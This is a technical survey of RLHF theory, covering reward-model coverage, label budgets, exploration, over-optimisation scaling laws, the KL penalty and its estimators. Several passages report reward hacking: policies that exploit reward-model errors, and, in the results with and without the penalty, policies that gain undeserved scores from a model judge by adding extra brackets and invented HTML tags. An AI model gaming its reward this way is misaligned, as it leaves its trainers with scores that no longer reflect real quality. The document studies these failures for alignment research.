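Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a reward model is exact except on one kind of response, which it overrates by 0.5. The reference model produces this kind once in a thousand responses, so the average error on its responses is 0.0005, which a routine test would probably miss. But reinforcement learning trains the policy towards overrated responses. If the trained policy produces them half the time, the average error is 0.25, which is 500 times larger. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this kind of error "decision-dependent", because optimisation changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

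Coverage measures how well the compared responses represent the responses that a policy produces. The strictest version takes the largest ratio, over all responses, between the policy's probability and the probability in the comparison data (here 500). Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted reward, $r^*$ for the true one, and *p* for the probability of a prompt and response together. They prove that

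$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_{r^*}(\pi)\big|\le C(\pi)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]},\qquad C(\pi)=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\Big(\frac{p_\pi(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

The KL penalty is the same in both objectives and cancels. In the example, *C* is 15.8 and the root-mean-square error on the training distribution is 0.0158. Their product is 0.25, the actual error, so the bound can be tight.

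The coefficient is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If coding questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage, the factor for prompts alone is about 5.

No finite dataset covers every possible policy well, so it matters which policies it has to cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that RLHF needs only partial coverage. Their argument starts from the fact that the trained policy must do at least as well as the reference model on the fitted objective. If the reward model's scores stay between −*R* and *R*, the policy can gain at most 2*R* in reward, so it can't have paid more than 2*R* in penalty, and

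$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The data therefore need to cover only policies within this distance of the reference model. The shortfall in *J* is then at most proportional to the coverage coefficient of those policies multiplied by the square root of the reward model's mean squared error. DPO, which has no bounded reward model and draws no new samples, needs coverage of all policies for a comparable guarantee.

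The "online data" in the title are new responses from the policy, scored by a frozen reward model. Nobody labels these responses, so the theorem applies to the usual three-stage recipe. Under the theorem, whether a fixed dataset is enough depends on its coverage.

This condition can be hard to meet, because a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small probability ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces that response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of only 0.22, but the ratio for that response is ten billion. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the coefficient is reasonably small.

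### How much accuracy varies between batches of comparisons

A reward model's average accuracy can hide large differences between sets of comparisons. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation system with openly available Pythia models. They trained reward models on 92,858 of the original comparisons, then measured how often each model agreed with the labellers on separate validation batches.

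| Validation comparisons | 1-billion-parameter reward model | 6.9-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries of Reddit posts | 62.8% | 68.9% |
| Batch 11 | 50.8% | 65.3% |
| Batch 13 | 77.1% | 74.5% |

On batch 11 the smaller model did no better than chance, and on batch 13 it beat the larger one. These results are averages over four random seeds, with standard deviations below 2.2 percentage points, so randomness in training doesn't explain the gap.

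Huang and colleagues found little documentation of the batches, and the cause remains unknown. One possible cause is that the training comparisons cover 47 different pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, while the validation comparisons cover 241. The labellers may also have differed, or some batches may have compared summaries that were closer in quality.

The larger reward model seems to be least accurate on the pairs where labellers were least sure. Its accuracy was 79.5% at confidence rating 1, fell to 58.9% at rating 4 and 58.1% at rating 6, and rose to 76.5% at rating 9. Huang and colleagues read rating 1 as very low confidence and were puzzled by the high accuracy there. However, the table has no rating 5, and the accuracies are roughly symmetrical around that gap, which suggests that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the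 other. On that reading, labellers were least sure near the middle of the scale, where accuracy was lowest.

### One dataset or repeated rounds of labels

Collecting every comparison before training, as in the InstructGPT recipe, can take far more labels than collecting them during training, as Christiano and colleagues did. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how large the difference can be.

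In each round of the procedure, the current policy generates a batch of response pairs, someone labels them, and a DPO update fits the next policy to the labels. Every round uses the original reference model. The first batch comes from the starting policy and may be mostly uninformative, but training on it still moves the policy closer to the target policy. The next batch therefore contains more responses like those the target policy produces. Comparisons between these responses are more informative, and the improvement compounds from round to round.

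Let *C* measure how much less informative comparisons can be when they come from a policy at the starting distance from the target, and let *R* be a bound on that distance in parameter space. To bring the parameters within ε of the target, the two approaches need roughly

$$n_{\text{fixed}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{repeated}}\approx\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

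comparisons. The first expression is a lower bound for any method that uses only comparisons sampled from the starting policy, so a cleverer loss function can't avoid it. In bad cases *C* grows like $e^R$. With *R* = 10 and ε = 0.01, a fixed dataset would then need about 220 million comparisons and repeated labelling about one million, ignoring constants and some logarithms.

Repeated labelling doesn't remove the initial difficulty. Both approaches need at least about *C* comparisons before they learn anything useful, because the first responses have to come from the starting policy. The analysis also suggests collecting larger batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters.

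Kim and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry preferences and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation. They also assume that the labels reflect the preferences one wants to learn, so if an AI judge replaces people, the policy converges to the judge's preferences. In their experiments on language models, DPO with fresh samples improved steadily and beat DPO on a fixed dataset. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each repetition helps less.

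### Whether the policy needs to explore

Standard theory requires more than fresh samples from the current policy. Suppose a learner chooses between two styles of answer, and the better style loses its first few comparisons. If the learner always uses the style with the higher estimated reward, it may never try the better one again. Textbook algorithms prevent this by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of options they are uncertain about (optimism). When no new data can be collected, they instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty (pessimism). Most RLHF systems do neither, and try new responses only because the policy samples at random.

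Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that greedy sampling can be enough under a KL penalty. Greedy sampling uses the best policy for the current reward estimate, with no exploration bonus, and that policy is still random. In each round, their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, obtains a preference between them, refits the reward to all the data so far and computes the new best policy exactly.

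This works partly because the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and normalises. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can fall below $e^{-1/\beta}$ times its reference probability. The policy can therefore still sample a response that lost comparisons by chance.

The penalty also limits the loss from small errors in the fitted reward. Suppose two responses have the same true reward and the same reference probability, and β is 1. If the fitted reward is 0.1 higher for one of them, the policy chooses that response 52.5% of the time, and the loss in *J* is about 0.00125. Halving the error reduces the loss to a quarter. Without the penalty, the learner would always choose the response with the higher estimated reward, and the worst possible loss would shrink only in proportion to the error.

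As a result, the total shortfall in *J* over *T* rounds grows at most like log *T*, while the usual bound without a KL penalty grows like √*T*. Ignoring constant factors, these bounds are about 14 and 1,000 after a million rounds. With a fixed dataset that covers the reference model, the greedy method comes within ε of the best *J* using a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε².

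The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to a known finite set of candidates, which Wu and colleagues note one can relax. The constants are a bigger problem. If the comparisons come from the reference model, the Bradley-Terry bound for a fixed dataset contains the factor

$$\frac{6}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}.$$

At β = 1 this is about 120. At β = 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used for summarisation, it is about 8 × 10¹⁹. Their reward scores also spanned far more than the one unit the theorem allows. The lower limit on probabilities is equally weak at β = 0.05, since $e^{-20}$ is about two billionths. Simulations with six actions and β = 1 agreed with the theory, and greedy sampling did only slightly worse than optimism, but these simulations don't test the range in which language models operate.

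Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gets much faster rates by asking only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first.

| | Shortfall in *J* (Wu and colleagues) | Shortfall of the top-ranked response (Kang) |
|---|---|---|
| Total over *T* rounds with new labels | grows like log *T* | stays bounded |
| Comparisons needed for error ε with a fixed dataset | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |

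These rates require the best response to beat every alternative by some minimum margin under every reward function in the learner's set of candidates. Kang defends this as a restriction to differences that users would notice. It is a strong assumption for whole responses, because changing one comma in the best response usually gives another that is nearly as good. The measure is also better suited to a system that uses the reward model to choose among responses than to one that deploys the randomised policy.

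Deliberate exploration can still reduce the number of labels needed. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a distribution computed in advance to make comparisons as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the required number of comparisons no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. But the method requires a separate calculation for every possible prompt. Under *J*, exploration is an *estimator choice*, because it changes how many labels the learner needs but not the target policy. The greedy results make exploration optional in principle, but their constants are too large to settle whether real systems need it.

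### Over-optimisation

Two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs in Huang and colleagues' reproduction show what poor coverage can lead to. They ended with KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and a higher penalised reward, the stated objective, than the other runs. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had begun to run words together without spaces. PPO had raised the penalised reward as intended, but the scores it was optimising were faulty.

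Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of many such runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

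Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where *a* and *b* are separate constants for each method. The first term describes the early gain, and the second describes the growing cost of the proxy's errors. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). They also varied the number of comparisons but found no equally clean law for its effect.

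Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model a response's gold reward as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses, so the most it can do is help a policy pick the best of those. The best of *N* normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, which leads to the bound

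$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence and *p* is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. Well-chosen comparisons can reach this order of gain. Once *K* exceeds roughly log(*pM*), moving further from the reference model brings no further benefit.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. For each dataset size *M*, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. If the gain is proportional to √(log *M*), increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

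The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Plain log *M* explained 99.0% in the same test, and did slightly better than √(log *M*) when the smallest proxy learned from noisy labels. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, so some of the measured benefit may come from more varied prompts. There were 300 comparisons per prompt, and the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with gradient-trained policies to future work.

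The theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but it doesn't imply that the score will fall. In the proofs, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, so optimising it harder can't lower the expected gold reward. The expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy has errors that selection exploits, such as overrating responses unlike any in its training data.

When the gold score starts to fall depends on the reward model. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a new way to train reward models, trained several existing types on 40,000 comparisons and tested them on unfamiliar prompts. With some, the gold score levelled off or declined once the KL divergence exceeded 2, which best-of-*n* reaches at about 19 samples. With the paper's own method, the score kept rising across the whole range tested. The gold judge in all these experiments is a model, so they measure how far a proxy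 departs from another model. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead aims to use repeated human ratings to predict, before any optimisation, how much people's ratings would improve.

### Dividing a budget between prompts, responses and labels

Tang and colleagues combine their coverage bound with the other sources of error in measuring a policy's performance. Suppose one evaluates a policy on *n* prompts with *m* responses each, using the learned reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result differs from the policy's true *J* by at most the sum of three terms:

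- **Sampling error**, from the finite number of prompts and responses. It is at most $(1+2\beta\tau)\big(\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/2n}+\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/2nm}\big)$, where τ is the limit at which the code clips each response's log-probability ratio when it estimates the KL penalty.
- **Reward-shift error**, which is the coverage coefficient times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution.
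- **Clipping error**, from changing the KL penalty in this way. More data doesn't reduce it.

If every response takes the same amount of compute, sampling error is smallest with one response per prompt, because extra responses can't make up for too few prompts. If processing a new prompt takes *c* times as much compute as generating one more response, the best number of responses per prompt is $c^{2/3}$, or 1 if that is larger. For example, $c = 8$ gives four responses. A version that accounts for variance gives a higher number when scores vary more within prompts than between them.

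This advice is about evaluation accuracy. It doesn't show that training should use one response per prompt, since RLOO needs at least two to compute its baseline.

Labels affect only the reward-shift error, which can easily be the largest term. With 10,000 prompts, one response each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is at most about 0.06. The reward model from the start of this section, which overrated one kind of response, had a reward-shift error of 0.25. Adding a million prompts would not change that error. New labels can reduce it by making the reward model more accurate on its training distribution, or by bringing that distribution closer to what the policy produces.

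Tang and colleagues don't derive how many labels to buy. Under Aouad and colleagues' law, doubling a dataset of 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by less than 3%. But that law assumes pairs chosen without any information about the rewards, so it doesn't limit the gain from labeling the current policy's responses.

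## The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Even a perfectly accurate reward model does not determine how to use its scores to train the policy. The standard objective in reinforcement learning is to maximize expected reward, which does not involve a reference model.

### What reward maximisation does on its own

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Expected reward is the average of these rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-reward response to a higher-reward one increases it. The policy that maximizes expected reward always produces C, whatever probabilities the reference model assigns. If several responses share the top reward, any split of probability among them is equally good.

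In textbook reinforcement learning, a deterministic policy is a perfectly good answer, since a chess program, for example, needs only one best move. When the policy is a language model, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the same outcome "distribution collapse". It differs from over-optimisation because it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. Whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model is for. Korbak and colleagues concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the single best output, but a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is and lets people sample several answers and take the most common one.

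### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The second form comes from writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and moving it inside the logarithm. The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the values in the denominator don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total *Z* gives a proper distribution:

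$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Since *Z* doesn't depend on the policy and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions agree, π* is the unique best policy. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this identity to point out that if a network can't represent π* exactly, maximising *J* means getting as close to π* as the network can, as measured by this divergence.

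In the example with β = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives the second row of the table.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
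| 0.1 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare responses two at a time, which removes *Z*:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

The coefficient β sets how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being rare under the reference model. C's reward is one unit higher than B's, but C is a third as likely under the reference model, so the optimal policy makes C more likely than B only when β is below 1/log 3, or about 0.91.

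### Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. They treat the reference model as a prior over responses, shift the rewards so that none is positive, and interpret $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that *y* meets the goal. The posterior is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}$, which is the best policy at β = 1. In the example, the shifted rewards of −2, −1 and 0 give likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and updating the prior gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 again. Maximising *J* becomes variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior by raising a lower bound:

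$$\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" concludes that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a divergence term produces a degenerate distribution, whereas some methods that minimise divergence from a target distribution work well and are not reinforcement learning. The Bayesian view also separates choosing the target from approximating it, so one could sample from the same target without training, for instance by generating responses from the reference model and rejecting bad ones.

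The derivation explains the penalty's form, provided that $e^{r}$ is a probability. This holds when $r$ is a classifier's log-probability that a text is inoffensive. A Bradley-Terry reward comes from the odds of winning a comparison, so treating $e^{r}$ as a probability requires a further assumption. The coefficient β is also hard to justify. Setting it to 0.5 squares every likelihood, which counts the same evidence twice, and setting it to 0.05 counts the evidence twenty times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing β.

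They also don't explain why, as Bai and colleagues found, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for π* partly explains this. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ, the best policy's gain in reward is exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

The choice of framework makes little practical difference, because both descriptions lead to the same objective and gradient. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, presents RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, but also uses baselines from reinforcement learning to make distribution matching less noisy. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise treat KL-penalised training as a way to condition a text-predicting model, though they are unsure whether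 this is the best description of RLHF.

### Protection against reward-model error

The usual justification, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also gives, is that the penalty keeps the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. This protection is limited because the penalty contains no information about which responses are good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training against an automatic checker that makes mistakes, shows that the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty guarantees a small probability of exploiting an error only if the reference model rarely exploits that error and the bound on the divergence is small.

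The three-response example shows both outcomes. If the reward model is wrong about C and C's true reward is 0, the expected true reward equals the probability of B. This is 0.30 for the reference model, peaks at 0.38 when β is about 1.1, and falls to 0.27 at β = 0.5 and to 0 without a penalty. If C's true reward is instead −1, the reference model's expected true reward is 0.20, and every finite value of β gives less. A small move away from the reference model helps only if the learned and true rewards are positively correlated on the reference model's responses, and in this second case the correlation is zero.

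### Preservation of diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into an entropy bonus, which favours spreading out probability, and a term favouring responses that are likely under the reference model. The best policy therefore gives every response a non-zero probability. The paper concludes that the policy can't collapse, but a non-zero probability can be tiny. At β = 0.1 in the table, the policy produces C 99.99% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that β = 0.001 is common. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one about 10⁴³ times more probable than the other.

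If two responses have equal rewards, the best policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, for any β. The penalty can therefore preserve variety that the reference model already has, but it never makes a rare answer more likely than a common one with the same reward.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the reference model produced more often. The best policy under the objective *J* keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so these runs drifted too far unless that model almost never wrote 2. One reason may be that the penalty for such drift is small. If the reference model wrote 1 in 80% of its valid answers, a policy that always wrote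 1 would score 0.22β lower in *J* than one that kept the ratio, or 0.0002 lower at β = 0.001.

Another reason, according to Dymetman, is that the network may be unable to represent the best policy. He trained a tiny model to write sequences of three tokens, with a reward of 1 if the first token matched the last. Each token could depend only on the one before it, so the model had no direct way to match the ends. Nine of the 27 possible sequences were valid. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on a single sequence. Dymetman also fitted the same small model to cover the full range of valid sequences. This version came much closer to that range, but its output was valid only about 39% of the time.

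Other objectives target diversity more directly. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of good responses to offset differences in their probability under the reference model, and many of their runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) keeps the reference model's distribution over correct answers as the target, but uses a family of divergences that trade precision against coverage. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability under the policy, so the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

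### The supervised model as starting point and anchor

The supervised model is both the policy's starting point and the reference model for the penalty. The formula for π* includes the reference model but not the starting point, so an ideal optimiser would reach the same policy from any starting point that gave every response some probability. In practice, the starting point determines which responses the policy samples first, and therefore what it can learn.

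Reference resets separate the two roles by periodically replacing the anchor with the current policy. If training converges before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. After *i* rounds, the policy is the best one for the original anchor with a coefficient of β/*i*, so two rounds at β = 1 give the policy in the table's row for β = 0.5.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a smaller β couldn't reproduce the effect of resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model in place of human judges. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, they made no real difference (82.5% against 82.0%). They attribute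 the gains to training dynamics, because the policy settles in flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. *ARMOR* (2026), however, found that a better anchor isn't always enough. When training continued from the stage where over-optimisation appears, with the best policy so far as the anchor, the usual penalty didn't produce stable improvement.

One can also remove the anchor, keep the starting point and stop early. Under natural policy gradient, in the idealised case where the policy can adjust each response's probability freely, log-probabilities change at a rate equal to the advantage:

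$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r],\qquad\text{so}\qquad\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}.$$

In this setting, training without a penalty and stopping at *t* gives exactly the best penalised policy with β = 1/*t*. Stopping at *t* = 2 gives the row for β = 0.5, and training for ever gives the collapsed policy.

The ordinary gradient updates used in RLHF move the policy along a different path. If the policy has one adjustable score per response, the gradient for each score is the response's advantage times its current probability. At the start of the example, the scores of B and C rise equally fast (0.3 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 1.5), although C's advantage is three times as large. Early stopping therefore favours already common responses more than the penalty does.

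The experimental evidence is mixed on whether the penalty does more than early stopping. In their 2022 study of over-optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted much like early stopping. When Ackermann and colleagues trained on a set of general instructions, they stopped every run early, and the penalty still helped.

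### Results with and without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on several types of reward, each with and without a penalty. The first group of results shows win rates against reference answers on general instructions, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Source of the reward | Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | No penalty | KL penalty |
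|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped when another model scored the answers. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge became almost useless at mathematics. In such runs, the policies learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. When a fixed rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. These are small models, but the error-protection argument predicts this pattern.

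Gradient regularisation is another possible protection. It penalises large policy gradients and, unlike the KL penalty, needs no reference model. Ackermann and colleagues found that it did better than the KL penalty in all seven comparisons.

With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula for π* becomes very simple. The best policy's odds of answering correctly are the reference model's odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. To reach 90% accuracy, Dymetman's version of this formula requires β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right half the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that any positive β leaves the best policy short of perfect accuracy. The size of the shortfall varies enormously:

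- At β = 1, a problem that the reference model solves half the time would reach only 73%.
- At β = 0.1, the same problem would be solved almost always, but one that the reference model solves once in a million attempts would reach only 2%.
- At β = 0.001, the shortfall is negligible on both.

Ablations on mathematics and reasoning are consistent with this. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics with penalty coefficients between 0.05 and 1, and smaller coefficients gave higher accuracy. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a penalty with β = 0.001 preserved accuracy when the model worked alone, while β = 0.1 lowered it by more than five percentage points compared with no penalty.

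Shah and colleagues also found that the penalty can help for a reason unrelated to reward errors. When the policy learned from samples that were several updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and some ways of adding one with β = 0.005 stabilised it. This may be why some laboratories use the penalty and others don't. Ackermann and colleagues list the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams among those that dropped it for rule-based rewards in 2025, and the Kimi team among those that kept it for stability.

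### When theory allows the penalty to go

Removing the penalty changes the optimum, so it is consistent with the theory only if the new optimum is acceptable. With a reliable checker, the policies that maximise reward are exactly those that always answer correctly. The penalty is then no longer needed to protect against reward errors, and the only remaining question is which correct policy to prefer.

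Even a very small penalty determines how the best policy spreads probability over correct answers. Dymetman shows that as the penalty weight β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions. At exactly zero, a policy that memorises one correct answer per problem scores as well as one that keeps them all, so the result depends on the starting point, the optimiser and when training stops. This may not matter for a mathematics problem with one numerical answer, but it does when people want to sample many different solutions.

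Under the four-way test, the penalty is *required* once *J* is the objective. Including it in *J* is *conditional* on the reward being unreliable away from the reference model, or on wanting to preserve some of that model's distribution. A reward model fitted to human comparisons is unreliable in this way, so the success of penalty-free training on mathematics doesn't show that RLHF can drop the penalty in general. If a run combines a correctness rule with a learned score for style, the learned score still needs a KL penalty or some other protection.

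## How the KL penalty is estimated and where it enters the code

Nobody can compute the KL divergence in *J* exactly because, like the policy gradient, it is an average over every possible response. Training code therefore estimates it from the responses that the policy writes during training. Both models assign a probability to each token of a response *y*, and the log-ratio of the two response probabilities is a sum over tokens:

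$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\ell_t,\qquad \ell_t=\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the prompt together with the tokens before $y_t$. The average of this sum over the policy's responses is the divergence. A single response gives a very noisy estimate of it, which can even be negative, although the divergence itself can't be. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, which means replacing part of a random estimate with its exact average. Most training code uses something cheaper that needs only the two probabilities of each sampled token.

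### Three estimators

Write *u* for the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's probability of it. The three common estimators are

$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

K1 is the log-ratio above. The other two come from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, which explains why K2 is a good though biased estimate of the divergence and how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low.

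Suppose a response is one token long. The policy writes A or B with probability 0.5 each, and the reference model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The true KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.223 nats.

| Estimator | Value if A comes up | Value if B comes up | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.693 |
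| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.155 |
| K3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

K3 equals K1 plus the term *u* − 1, and it is never negative. The average of *u* under the policy is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1, so *u* − 1 averages zero and leaves the estimate unbiased. Because *u* − 1 tends to be high when K1 is low, adding it cancels most of the noise.

K3 is clearly the better choice for plotting the divergence during a run. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method without a critic that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also uses it to train the policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual reasons, that K3 has lower variance and can't be negative. Both are reasons to prefer K3 for estimating the divergence's value, but training depends on the gradient.

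### Two places to put the penalty

Early PPO code, such as that of Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al., puts the penalty in the reward. It computes K1 for each sampled token, subtracts β times K1 from the reward, and treats the penalised reward as a constant. The policy gradient multiplies this constant by the gradient of the log-probability.

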